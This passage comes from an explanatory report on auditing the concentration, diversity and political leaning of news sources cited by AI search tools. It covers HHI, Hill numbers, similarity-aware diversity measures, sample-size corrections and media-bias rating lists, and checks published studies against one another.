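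These models are now well over a year old, so the figures should not be applied to current products. The figures also cover only citations to news sites.

### British news and the Nielsen comparison

An effective number of 12 doesn't by itself show whether AI systems are more concentrated than other ways of finding news. The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen attempted that comparison for Britain in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms* (2026). He calculated the HHI for four AI tools from their ten most cited news brands. He then compared the results with 2017 figures for online news that people reached directly or through search, aggregators or social media, and with figures for television and print. He concluded that the AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

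The AI data come from *AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In October and November 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 100 news queries written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google produced an overview for 61 of the queries. Powell and Jung analysed more than 2,500 links. They included only links in the text of an answer and counted each link once per answer.

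Two sets of percentages from the study have been published. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) gives the share of each tool's publisher citations that went to its most cited brand. *Revealed* (2026), a press release from the think tank IPPR, gives the percentage of answers that used that brand.

| Tool | Top brand | Share of news citations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
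| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |

The HHI must be calculated from shares of citations, because shares of answers add up to more than 100% when answers cite several brands, and squaring them inflates the result. For ChatGPT, the Guardian's share of answers would alone add 0.58² = 0.34 to the index, while its share of citations would add 0.07.

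The choice matters for Nielsen's strongest claim, that the AI tools are even more concentrated than direct visits to news sites. The Reuters Institute's *Mapping Online News for Computer Users in the UK* (2017) tracked the desktop and laptop browsing of more than 3,400 people for a month. According to a news article about the study, *Reuters Institute report highlights UK readers behaviours on desktop*, the BBC received 50% of direct traffic, and Mail Online and the Guardian 11% each. Those three shares give an HHI of at least 0.274.

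ChatGPT can't have reached that level if its top brand had 27% of its news citations. Its HHI would be highest if three brands had 27% each and a fourth had the remaining 19%, which gives 0.255. The real figure was probably much lower, since Tobitt reports that the top brand was on average four times as prominent as the runner-up.

Nielsen describes his inputs as each brand's "share of reference", which could mean either column of the table. He may have used shares of answers or rescaled the top ten brands to total 100%, either of which would raise the index. His 2017 figures may differ somewhat from those in the news article, though they appear to come from the same tracking data. Based on the published citation shares, the claim about direct visits does not hold for ChatGPT and is doubtful for the other three tools.

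The comparison with search, social media and aggregators is better supported. Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals*, found that traffic from all three was much less concentrated than direct traffic. Their top brands alone give AI Overviews an HHI of at least 0.17 and Gemini one of at least 0.14.

Nielsen warns that the data aren't directly comparable. The 2017 figures cover what people chose to read, whereas the 2025 figures cover links that tools displayed in response to invented queries. News made up 40% of the links, so each tool's score is based on an average of about 250 news citations. The BBC's position also depends on access. It blocks AI crawlers and didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, while the Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI. A change in one contract or crawler setting could alter these scores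 considerably.

### Baidu and Google

Li and colleagues compared Baidu's Chinese AI summaries with Google's in the summer of 2026. They drew 500 queries at random from MS MARCO, a public collection of real Bing searches, and machine-translated them into Chinese. One researcher checked 100 translations and found them all acceptable. The counts below are by host, the full name of a site including any subdomain.

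| Setting | Summaries | References | Hosts | Top host | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Chinese | 410 | 6,154 | 443 | 27.1% | 0.895 |
| Google, Chinese | 487 | 9,053 | 2,843 | 6.6% | 0.500 |
| Google, English | 484 | 8,061 | 2,677 | 5.5% | 0.462 |

Baidu is more concentrated on every measure here, so the weakness of the Gini index doesn't explain this result. Using the same list of 3,183 hosts for both Chinese settings widens the gap, to 0.99 for Baidu and 0.55 for Google. The top shares imply an effective number at order 2 of at most 14 for Baidu and at least 15 for Google's Chinese summaries, and Google's true figure is probably far higher.

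However, the top shares conflict with the paper's counting rule, under which a host counts at most once per summary. With 410 summaries, a host could have at most 410 of Baidu's 6,154 references, or 6.7%. The reported 27.1% is about 1,670 references, or four per summary. Google's 6.6% in Chinese is also above its maximum of 5.4%. The counts seem to include repeated links to the same site within a summary, which would raise Baidu's concentration if its summaries repeat sites more often.

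The number of distinct hosts would be the same under either rule. Google's Chinese summaries cited more than six times as many hosts as Baidu's, with about one and a half times as many references. The grouping of hosts may understate Baidu's concentration, because Li and colleagues counted Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform as three separate hosts. All three were among its most cited, so merging them would raise Baidu's top share.

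### What small samples do to the scores

An auditor who collects ten citations can't find more than ten outlets, however many the system uses. Suppose a system cites 100 outlets equally often, so that its true HHI is 0.01. In a sample of n independent citations, the average HHI will be:

HHI + (1 − HHI)/n

With ten citations this is 0.109, which gives an effective number of about 9. The effective number is about 29 with 40 citations and about 91 with 1,000. Small samples therefore make a system look less diverse than it is. The bias is worst for the number of outlets and for low orders, because these depend most on rare outlets that a small sample misses.

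For the HHI there is a simple correction:

Corrected HHI = Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

This is the probability that two different citations from the sample go to the same outlet. For system A it is 328/1,560 = 0.21 instead of 0.23, and the effective number rises from 4.3 to 4.8. The formula assumes that citations are independent, but citations in the same answer tend to be alike, so the auditor can use only pairs from different questions.

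The Gini index is usually biased the other way. In a very small sample, most outlets have one citation each, so they look equal and the index is close to 0. It generally rises as the sample grows and popular sites collect more citations than the rest. Too small a sample can therefore make a system's citations look narrow by the effective number but evenly spread by the Gini index.

This may partly explain a result that seems to contradict Nielsen's. Zhang and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing, and found a lower Gini index, meaning less concentration, for all six AI systems. When they tested the differences by resampling the queries 1,000 times, Grok and Gemini differed significantly from both search engines and ChatGPT differed significantly from Google, but Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode showed no significant difference.

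The three systems that differed also had the fewest citations. Grok had about 62,000, Gemini 183,000 and ChatGPT 207,000, while Copilot had the most, at just over a million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low citation counts may partly explain why Gemini and Grok differed. Resampling estimates random error fairly well, but it doesn't remove the bias from low citation counts, because each resample of Grok's answers has as few citations as the original.

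Ecologists deal with unequal samples by rarefaction, which cuts the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. Leinster poses the problem with one survey that finds 10 species among 50 animals and another that finds 18 among 100. The same question arises if one system cites 10 outlets in 50 citations and another cites 18 in 100. The auditor draws 50 of the 100 citations at random, counts the outlets, and averages the count over many draws. There is also an exact formula for the average, where N is the size of the larger sample and m the size of the draw:

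Expected outlets = Σ [1 − C(N − xᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m citations from N, so the fraction is the chance that the draw misses outlet i.

The answer to Leinster's question depends on how the 100 citations are spread across the 18 outlets. If each outlet has five or six citations, a draw of 50 citations will include 17.6 outlets on average, and the second system is clearly more diverse. If one outlet has 83 citations and the other 17 have one each, the average is 1 + 17/2 = 9.5 outlets, slightly below the first system's 10.

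Yang's counts of news sites need to be adjusted for sample size. Perplexity's 1,430 sites came from 19,826 news citations and Google's 881 from 5,396, so an unknown part of Perplexity's lead is due to its larger sample. The conversations are public, so another researcher could draw random samples of Perplexity's answers, each containing about 5,400 news citations, and recalculate every measure. The samples should be made up of whole answers, or whole questions where there are several runs, for the same reason as in a bootstrap.

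Equal sample sizes still favour the less diverse system. Forty citations may reveal nearly every outlet that a narrow system uses but only a fraction of those that a broad one uses, which shrinks the apparent gap. Coverage-based comparison addresses this by making the samples equally complete. Coverage is the share of the system's citations, in the long run, that go to outlets already in the sample. A simple estimate is:

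Coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of outlets cited exactly once. System C has eight such outlets among 48 citations, so its estimated coverage is about 83%, and roughly one in six further citations would go to an outlet it hasn't cited yet. System A has none, so its estimated coverage is 100%, which is probably optimistic given only 40 citations.

Cutting C down to 40 citations leaves an average of 14.6 outlets, compared with A's 8. To match the samples by coverage instead, the auditor cuts A down to about 15 citations, where its coverage is also 83%. Those citations contain about 6 outlets on average, compared with C's 16. C therefore has 1.8 times as many outlets as A at equal size and about 2.6 times as many at equal coverage.

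Neither method recovers outlets that no sample contained. If the smallest sample is very small, matching the others to it discards most of their data, so an auditor would do better to collect more answers from the system with the smallest sample. For broad systems, the order-2 score is the safest to compare when samples are limited.

### Within an answer and across answers

All the published concentration scores above pool the citations from many answers. A reader who asks one question sees only one of those answers, and the pooled score may describe it badly. Suppose three systems each answer eight questions with four links per answer:

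- System X cites the same four outlets in every answer.
- System Y gives all four links in an answer to one outlet, and each of its four outlets serves two questions.
- System Z cites four outlets in every answer and never uses an outlet twice.

X and Y have the same pooled counts, with eight citations to each of four outlets. But a user of X sees four outlets in each answer and a user of Y sees only one.

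Ecologists separate these levels when they sample species in several plots of a forest. They call the average diversity within a plot alpha, the diversity of all plots together gamma, and the difference between plots beta. Van Dam explains that for Hill numbers the three are linked by multiplication:

D_γ = D_α × D_β

In an audit, each answer counts as a plot. Alpha is e raised to the average entropy within an answer, with answers weighted by their number of citations, and gamma is the order-1 effective number for all the citations together. Beta is gamma divided by alpha. It equals 1 if every answer has the same mix of outlets and rises as the answers share fewer of them. Order 1 is the natural choice because, as van Dam notes, only it both meets the usual requirements for a diversity measure and splits into independent components.

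| System | Within an answer (alpha) | Between answers (beta) | All answers (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Concentration also differs between the two levels in real systems. In Zhang and colleagues' data, an AI answer cited 3.4 domains on average, while a page of ordinary search results contained 7.3. The AI systems were narrower within an answer, even though their pooled citations looked slightly less concentrated. Baidu shows the opposite pattern. Each of its summaries has a long list of references, but all 410 summaries together cite only 443 hosts.

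An auditor studying what one person learns should give most weight to alpha. Gamma is more relevant to the effect on publishers or on what the public as a whole reads. High beta isn't good or bad in itself, because answers about rents and answers about football ought to cite different outlets. Beta is more informative when the auditor calculates it for questions on a single subject. A low value across 50 questions about rent control would mean that the system cites the same few outlets whatever aspect of the policy the user asks about.

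Small samples can make alpha much too low, since an answer with four links can't score above 4. Beta, which is gamma divided by alpha, is then too high. The auditor should report the average number of links per answer next to alpha, and compare beta only between systems whose answers are of similar length. An audit that scores alpha also needs the original link counts, because removing repeated links within an answer, as presence weighting does, gives every outlet in it equal weight and reduces its diversity to a count of outlets.

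Concentration can also be averaged across systems. IPPR states in its report summary that the most cited source accounted for 34% of all journalistic sources in AI answers. That figure is the average of the top brand's share in each of four tools. The top brand was the Guardian in two tools and the BBC in the other two, so no single brand had 34% overall. The BBC's average share across the four tools was 18%, because ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. Weighting the tools by number of users would reduce the BBC's share further if, as IPPR says, ChatGPT is the most widely used of them in Britain.

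## Allowing for sources that resemble one another

The effective number of sources treats all outlets as completely different from one another. If an answer about rent control cites ten outlets once each, its effective number is 10, even if all ten printed the same agency report. The reader gets only one reporter's account, and if that reporter misread a survey figure, all ten outlets repeat the mistake. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the figure is right.

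An auditor can merge exact copies. In the earlier example of eight pages about rent control, three original reports accounted for five, two and one of the pages. Merging the copies gives an effective number of 2.1 at order 2, compared with 4.0 when counting by outlet. But merging requires a yes-or-no decision, and many cases fall in between. A newspaper may add two local interviews to an agency story, and two papers with one owner may share a politics desk but not a housing reporter. Scores that account for the degree of similarity can handle these cases.

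### Rao-Stirling diversity

Researchers in bibliometrics met the same problem when they tried to measure how interdisciplinary a paper or journal is. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, wrote that perhaps the most common indicator since the 1980s had been the percentage of a paper's citations that go outside its discipline. Other studies used Shannon entropy, which combines variety and evenness. Neither indicator includes disparity, which is how different the fields are from one another. A team from biology and chemistry would score the same as a team from chemistry and anthropology. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2017) use this example in *Betweenness and Diversity in Journal Citation Networks as Measures of Interdisciplinarity* to explain why distance between fields matters.

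In 2007 Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, set out a general framework with variety, evenness and disparity as the three parts of diversity. Rafols and Meyer applied it to citations. The formula also goes back to work by the statistician C. R. Rao, so bibliometricians call it Rao-Stirling diversity:

Δ = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to outlet i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between outlets i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The result is the average distance between two citations picked at random, with replacement. If all the outlets are completely different, it equals 1 minus the HHI. Some papers count each pair of outlets once instead of twice, which halves the score, so an auditor should check this before comparing published figures.

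Rao-Stirling scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Ten equally cited and completely different outlets score 0.90, and twenty score only 0.95. Converting each score Δ to 1/(1 − Δ) turns these into 10 and 20. Leydesdorff and colleagues note that percentage comparisons then make sense, so a converted score 20% higher means 20% more diversity.

### An effective number that includes similarity

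The mathematician Tom Leinster and the ecologist Christina Cobbold extended the whole family of Hill numbers in the same way in 2012. They start from similarities, zᵢⱼ, which also run from 0 to 1 and are usually 1 minus the distance. For each outlet, the auditor first calculates how similar it is, on average, to a randomly chosen citation:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Leinster calls this the outlet's ordinariness. A rarely cited outlet can still be ordinary if it resembles one that the system cites often. The diversity of order q is then:

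D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

At order 2 this simplifies to 1/Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ, the same as the converted Rao-Stirling score. The result is an effective number of completely different outlets.

Suppose an answer cites four sources equally. Three are newspapers that rewrote the same agency story, with a similarity of 0.8 between each pair, and the fourth is an unrelated university study. Of the sixteen ordered pairs, four match a source with itself and score 1, six match two different newspapers and score 0.8, and six match a newspaper with the study and score 0. The average similarity is (4 + 4.8)/16 = 0.55, so the effective number is 1/0.55 = 1.82. If the three newspapers were identical, the average would be 10/16 and the effective number 1.6. Merging them into one source with a 75% share also gives 1.6, so it makes no difference whether the auditor merges identical sources first.

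| Score | All four unrelated | Three with similarity 0.8 | Three identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Stirling | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Leinster-Cobbold, order 1 | 4 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| Leinster-Cobbold, order 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 4 | 2.52 | 1.75 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 4 | 2.04 | 1.6 |

The fall from 4 to 1.82 may look too steep for sources that are only 80% alike. Leinster gives a way to check whether a similarity is reasonable. The auditor decides how many sources, d, an equal mix of two sources should count as, and the similarity should then be 2/d − 1. With a similarity of 0.8, two newspapers count as only 1.11 sources. If the auditor thinks the local interviews make the pair count as 1.5 sources, the similarity should be 0.33, which raises the effective number in the example to 2.67.

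An auditor can estimate the order-2 score without sorting pages into outlets, by drawing pairs of citations at random, judging how similar the two pages in each pair are, averaging the results and taking the reciprocal. A few hundred pairs could be rated by hand, so the method is practical for a small audit. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) extends the measure to groups within a larger collection. In an audit, this would give each answer its own score and show which answers use sources that the system rarely cites elsewhere.

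### The Vendi score

Machine learning researchers have a related measure called the Vendi score, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend to every order. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all N items in a collection. After dividing every entry by N, the auditor finds the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how far the items fall into separate clusters. The eigenvalues then take the place of shares in the formula for Hill numbers:

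Vendi score = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

In the example with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. The largest represents what the three newspapers have in common, the second represents the university study, and the two smallest represent the differences between the newspapers. At order 1 the Vendi score is 2.52, well above the Leinster-Cobbold number of 1.95. At order 2 the Vendi score equals the Leinster-Cobbold number calculated with each similarity squared, so 0.8 counts as 0.64. Partial similarity therefore lowers the Vendi score less, and an auditor shouldn't compare a Vendi score from one study with a Leinster-Cobbold number from another.

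Pasarkar and Dieng argue that measures based on average similarity can fail to reflect differences between members of the same group, which is a reason to prefer Vendi. They also found that the order-1 score could be too low when one category was rare, such as about 3 for a collection with four categories. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of AI-generated images, but such low orders are riskier in an audit because small samples bias them most.

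The Vendi score also breaks down if any eigenvalue is negative, which can happen when the auditor sets similarities by hand. Suppose outlet B is a joint venture between the owners of A and C. If B has a similarity of 1 to both, while A and C have a similarity of 0 to each other, one eigenvalue is negative. Setting B's similarity to each at 0.5 removes the negative eigenvalue and describes joint ownership better.

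### The dispute over combining the three parts

Rao-Stirling diversity has critics within bibliometrics. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*, objected that a formula with two factors, shares and distances, can't properly cover three concepts. He was also unhappy with its results. In a ranking of 20 cities by the diversity of their patents, Rotterdam and Jerusalem came above Shanghai and Beijing. He proposed measuring each part separately and multiplying the results. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, give the revised formula, called DIV:

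DIV = (n/N) × (1 − G) × Σ dᵢⱼ / [n(n − 1)]

The first factor is relative variety, the number of outlets cited (n) divided by the number available (N). The second is evenness, calculated from the Gini index (G). The third is disparity, the unweighted average of the distances between different outlets.

The new formula ranked Shanghai first and Beijing second, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The 2018 version multiplied by G instead of 1 − G, so it gave uneven portfolios higher scores. Its ranking of the cities was also almost identical to a ranking by number of patent classes (rank correlation 0.997). Cities with more patents tend to have patents in more classes, and a search-using model would likewise tend to score higher on DIV just because the auditor had collected more of its citations.

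The better argument for DIV is that it always rises when one of its three parts rises and the other two stay the same. Ronald Rousseau, a mathematician who works on bibliometrics, had shown that Rao-Stirling diversity can fail this test. The table shows how with three outlets. The Herald and the Valley Post are near copies, with a similarity of 0.9, and the tenants' union has nothing in common with either. DIV*, which Rousseau proposed, is DIV multiplied by N.

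| Shares: Herald / Valley Post / union | DIV* | Leinster-Cobbold, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 2.10 | 1.88 |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 45 / 10 / 45 | 1.61 | 2.02 |

The three shares become equal in the second row, which raises DIV* but lowers both the Leinster-Cobbold number and Rao-Stirling diversity. Whether that drop is a fault depends on whether citations should be spread evenly across source names or across sources that differ from one another. For an audit, the drop seems right, because two thirds of the citations now go to two nearly identical sources.

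The last two rows show a weakness of DIV. The near copies get 90% of the citations in the third row, and the union gets almost half in the fourth, but DIV* is the same for both because its disparity factor ignores how often a system cites each outlet. Rousseau published this objection in 2019, and also objected that N is often unknown, as it is for outlets on the web, and that DIV isn't an effective number, so percentage changes in it mean little.

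In their reply, *Diversity Measurement* (2019), Leydesdorff and colleagues adopted DIV*, which answers the objections about N and percentages. They conceded that their disparity factor loses information about the shares, but kept the simpler formula because putting the shares back would have counted evenness twice.

Another problem with DIV* is that its value depends on whether the auditor merges identical outlets. In the earlier example with three identical newspapers and a university study, DIV* is 2.0 if the auditor keeps the newspapers separate and 1.5 if the auditor merges them. The Leinster-Cobbold number is 1.6 either way.

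The evenness factor, 1 − G, has since been criticized too. Rousseau (2023) points out in *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinariedad y diversidad* that its range depends on the number of categories. With two outlets it can't fall below 0.5, while with a hundred it can fall to 0.01. It therefore mixes evenness with variety, which DIV was supposed to avoid. Leydesdorff had relied on a 1998 paper in which Rousseau and others defended the Gini index as a measure of evenness, so Rousseau was correcting his own work. A simple fix is to multiply G by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of categories, before subtracting it from 1. Rousseau prefers a different replacement, DIV**, but doesn't present it as the final answer.

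Other researchers report the parts separately. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) gives variety, evenness and average disparity alongside the Rao-Stirling score. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because they treated interdisciplinarity as a single property. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) distinguishes "proximal" research, which draws on many neighbouring fields, from "distal" research, which draws more evenly on fields that are far apart. A single score could hide a similar difference between a system that cites thirty similar newspapers and one that cites a newspaper, a court ruling and a landlords' survey.

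Van Dam calculates total diversity as the product of variety, evenness and disparity, so nobody has to choose weights for them. He describes each type by its features and measures how much the features overlap across the whole set. He applied this method to American industries, using the occupations they employ as features. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960, as employment spread more evenly. However, after allowing for shared occupations, the total fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000, because industries increasingly employed the same kinds of worker.

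Van Dam also argues that similarities between pairs can miss overlap in a larger group. Suppose two answers each cite three articles on rent control, and each article makes three arguments. In the first answer, all three articles share one argument, so the reader sees seven different arguments. In the second, each pair of articles shares a different argument, so the reader sees six. In both answers, any two articles share one of the five arguments they make between them, so Rao-Stirling, Leinster-Cobbold and Vendi scores based on those pairs are the same for both answers. Van Dam's totals are 2.08 for the first and 1.89 for the second. However, his method needs a list of features for every source, which takes a lot of work in a large audit. The range of his evenness factor, the effective number divided by the number of types, also depends on the number of types, as the range of 1 − G does.

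An auditor can use van Dam's arithmetic without his list of features by reporting the number of outlets cited, their effective number, and their effective number after allowing for similarity. For the four sources with three rewritten agency stories, these are 4, 4 and 1.82 at order 2. Dividing the second number by the first gives an evenness of 1, and dividing the third by the second gives a disparity of 0.45. Multiplying 4 × 1 × 0.45 gives the total of about 1.8. Both effective numbers must use the same order. The disparity figure will depend partly on the shares, which is useful for measuring how much of what the system cites is repetitive.

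### Building the distance matrix

All of these scores except van Dam's need a matrix, a table of the distance or similarity between every pair of sources. The choice of matrix can matter more than the formula.

| Basis | A way to score similarity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1 for the same owner, less for joint ventures | Newsrooms with one owner may work independently |
| Audience overlap | People who visit both outlets, divided by people who visit either | A small outlet scores low against a large one even if they share all its readers |
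| Text embeddings | Closeness of numerical summaries of the pages' text | Opposing articles on one subject can look alike |
| Political leaning | Closeness on a left-right scale | Outlets with the same politics may report independently |
| Country | A fixed value, such as 0.5, for the same country | Treats a national broadcaster and a local blog as similar |
| Source type | A fixed value, such as 0.5, for the same type | Depends on how the auditor defines the types |

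Bibliometricians often calculate distances from citation patterns, so that two journals are close if the same journals cite them. An auditor could similarly treat two outlets as close if a model cites them for the same questions, but it is safer to calculate the distances from outside data. Otherwise they would depend on the systems under audit, and a system could appear more diverse because its own citations had shaped the distances.

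Similarity scores from text embeddings need rescaling before use. If even unrelated news articles have a similarity of 0.5, the order-2 effective number can never exceed 2, however many outlets a system cites. The auditor should measure the typical similarity of unrelated pages and set that level to zero.

Changing the similarity matrix can reverse a diversity ranking, as Leinster shows with butterflies from the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. With every species treated as completely different, the order-2 diversity is 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.4 and the understorey only to 2.8. The canopy falls further because most of its butterflies belonged to three species of one genus.

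The same thing can happen with news sources. Suppose System P cites four British sources equally: two newspapers with the same owner, a tenants' union and a university. System Q cites four newspapers equally, each from a different country and with a different owner. The table gives two sources a similarity of 1 if they have the same owner and 0.5 if they are of the same type or from the same country.

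| Matrix | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2.67 | 4 |
| Source type | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Country | 1.6 | 4 |

Q is more diverse by ownership and country, and P by source type. Averaging the three matrices can put either one ahead, depending on the weights. With equal weights, Q leads by 2.67 to 2.29. If source type has 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, P leads by 2.58 to 2.11. Leinster describes such opposing results as "a feature, not a bug", since each matrix measures a different kind of diversity.

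Leinster points out that leaving similarity out is also a choice, equivalent to using a matrix in which different sources have nothing in common, and that it can only overstate diversity or leave it unchanged. It is better to choose the matrix that fits the question and include it in the published plan. To find out how much independent evidence supports an answer, an auditor should base similarity on copied text and shared reporting. Source type and political leaning are more relevant to the range of perspectives. Where the similarity values are judgements, such as 0.5 for two sources of the same type, the auditor should repeat the calculation with higher and lower values and report whether the ranking of systems changes.

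## Scoring the political leaning of cited outlets

A leaning score is a number that places an outlet on a left-right scale. Auditors usually take scores from an existing list, match them to the outlets a system cites, and report the average score or each side's share of the citations. List compilers use different kinds of evidence, so the same outlet can be rated left-leaning on one list and centrist on another.

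### Ratings by editors and panels

Many audits use Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website. According to its *Methodology*, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from an outlet, then give it four marks between −10 (left) and +10 (right). Economic outlook and social values each count for 35% of the score, and balance in news reporting and bias in opinion pieces each count for 15%. The site labels outlets that score from −1.9 to +1.9 "least biased".

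Suppose a European newspaper supports its country's welfare state (−5 for economics) and mildly liberal social policies (−2.5), but gets 0 for both its news reporting and its opinion pieces. Its Media Bias/Fact Check score is 0.35 × (−5) + 0.35 × (−2.5), or −2.6, which counts as left-centre. Yet the paper might be in the middle of its own country's politics and report the news evenly. The site acknowledges that its scale mainly suits the United States.

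AllSides, an American news site, sorts outlets into five categories from left to right and scores them from −6 to +6. It asks Americans to rate articles without telling them the outlet, and it convenes panels of reviewers from the left, centre and right. AllSides averages each political group's ratings separately before combining them, so one side can't decide the result by having more raters.

Ratings can change abruptly. In December 2025, AllSides moved The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, from "lean right" to "left" after reviewing 15 of its headlines and seven of its articles. Auditors should therefore record the date of the ratings they use and apply the same version to every system.

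### Scores from audiences

Another approach is to look at who shares an outlet's articles. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and counted the domains that users linked to between May 2011 and April 2022. Each of about 129,000 domains has the score:

Leaning = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the proportion of Republican users who shared a link to the domain, and d is the proportion of Democratic users who did. The score runs from −1 (only Democrats shared it) to +1 (only Republicans did). CNN scores −0.132, so a Republican was about 77% as likely as a Democrat to share a CNN link.

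This method covers far more sites than reviewers could read, but it measures each outlet's audience rather than its content. A user who quotes someone's post to mock the linked article counts as sharing the article. The data also stop in 2022, so they miss later changes in outlets and their readers.

A score of zero on this scale is not quite neutral, because Democrats in the data shared more different domains on average (74.9) than Republicans did (54.5). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores this difference. A domain that users of each party shared in proportion to those averages would score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or −0.16. CNN's score is almost exactly that, so its audience is typical by this standard.

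| List | Evidence | Range | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Reviewers' marks for positions and reporting | −10 to +10 | Centrist by the site's definitions |
| AllSides | Blind surveys and mixed panels | −6 to +6 | Centrist in the average judgement of left, centre and right |
| DomainDemo | Links shared by American voters | −1 to +1 | Equal sharing rates in the two parties |

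### Missing ratings, cut-off points and foreign outlets

Most pages that a search-using model cites have no leaning score. Zhang and colleagues found that Media Bias/Fact Check covered only 9% of the domains from Bing and 29% of those from ChatGPT, with the other six systems in between. Wikipedia made up about a third of the rated citations. About half of the ratings gave only a category, such as "left-centre", so the researchers used the average score for that category.

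Suppose 20% of a system's citations have scores, with an average of −2 on a scale from −10 to +10. If the rest could have any score, the average for all citations could be from −8.4 to +7.6. Many unscored pages, such as a city's rent tables, have no obvious leaning, so the real uncertainty is smaller. But a tenants' union and a landlords' association may be unscored too, and both take sides. The auditor should state the share of citations with a score and describe the result as the leaning of those citations only.

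The choice of cut-off points matters as much. Yang, who also led the DomainDemo project, used its scores in his study of news citations in Search Arena and set the boundaries of the centre at −0.33 and +0.33. An outlet therefore counted as left-leaning only if Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share it. CNN, the Guardian, the Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail all fell in the centre, although British readers would put the Guardian on the left and the Daily Mail on the right. Moving the boundaries to ±0.1 would make CNN left-leaning.

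American audience data are even less suitable for scoring foreign outlets. Yang's left-leaning group includes Spain's El País, France's Le Monde, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC. Few American voters share links to these sites, and the politics of those who do may not reflect the politics of the site. Even among questions in English, the left-leaning share of news citations was about 10 percentage points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for users in the United States, after adjusting for the system and question type. Part of that difference probably comes from citations to foreign outlets.

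An article's stance can differ from its outlet's leaning. A conservative newspaper may publish a column in favour of rent control, and a liberal one may interview an economist who thinks rent control reduces the supply of homes. Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, has at least three analysts (one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right) rate each article, and builds its outlet scores from those ratings. This gives the outlet score a clearer basis, but an average over many articles still can't show what the cited article argues.

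### Three models against Google News

For their comparison with Google News, Minici and colleagues collected lists of articles on 24 topics at 8 p.m. every day from 15 to 21 May 2025. The topics included the war in Gaza, American tariffs, abortion, gun control and the Polish presidential election. About half came from ProCon.org's list of controversial issues, and they used Wikipedia article titles to keep the wording neutral. In total, they collected 504 answers from the models and 168 lists from Google News.

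| System | Articles listed | Distinct domains | Outlets per topic | Leaning compared with Google News | Factual rating compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 | Further right | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 | Further right | Slightly lower |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 | Slightly further left | No clear difference |

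The gap in outlets per topic was statistically significant for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude but not for Gemini (p = 0.093). The models listed different numbers of articles, but adjusting for this did not change the results.

The researchers converted Media Bias/Fact Check's categories to a seven-point scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). They compared the systems with a statistical model that controlled for the topic and each article's position in the list. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude shifted to the right (p < 0.001), and Gemini shifted to the left, with weaker evidence (p = 0.03). However, all the differences were small, falling between about −0.2 and +0.2 on a scale where one point separates "least biased" from "right-centre".

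The models' limited use of some outlets may explain part of the shift. Google News featured the New York Times and the Guardian much more prominently than the models did, and American raters usually place both papers left of centre. If a model can't read them because of blocked crawlers or missing licences, its average leaning score moves to the right even if it has no preference for conservative outlets. Claude also listed more official and campaigning sites, including those of the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. A leaning score for the White House's site would go out of date whenever the presidency changed parties.

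The researchers repeated the test with 16 descriptions of the user, combining wealth, sex, age and left or right politics. None changed the results significantly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models, so the findings are better evidence about the method than about current products.

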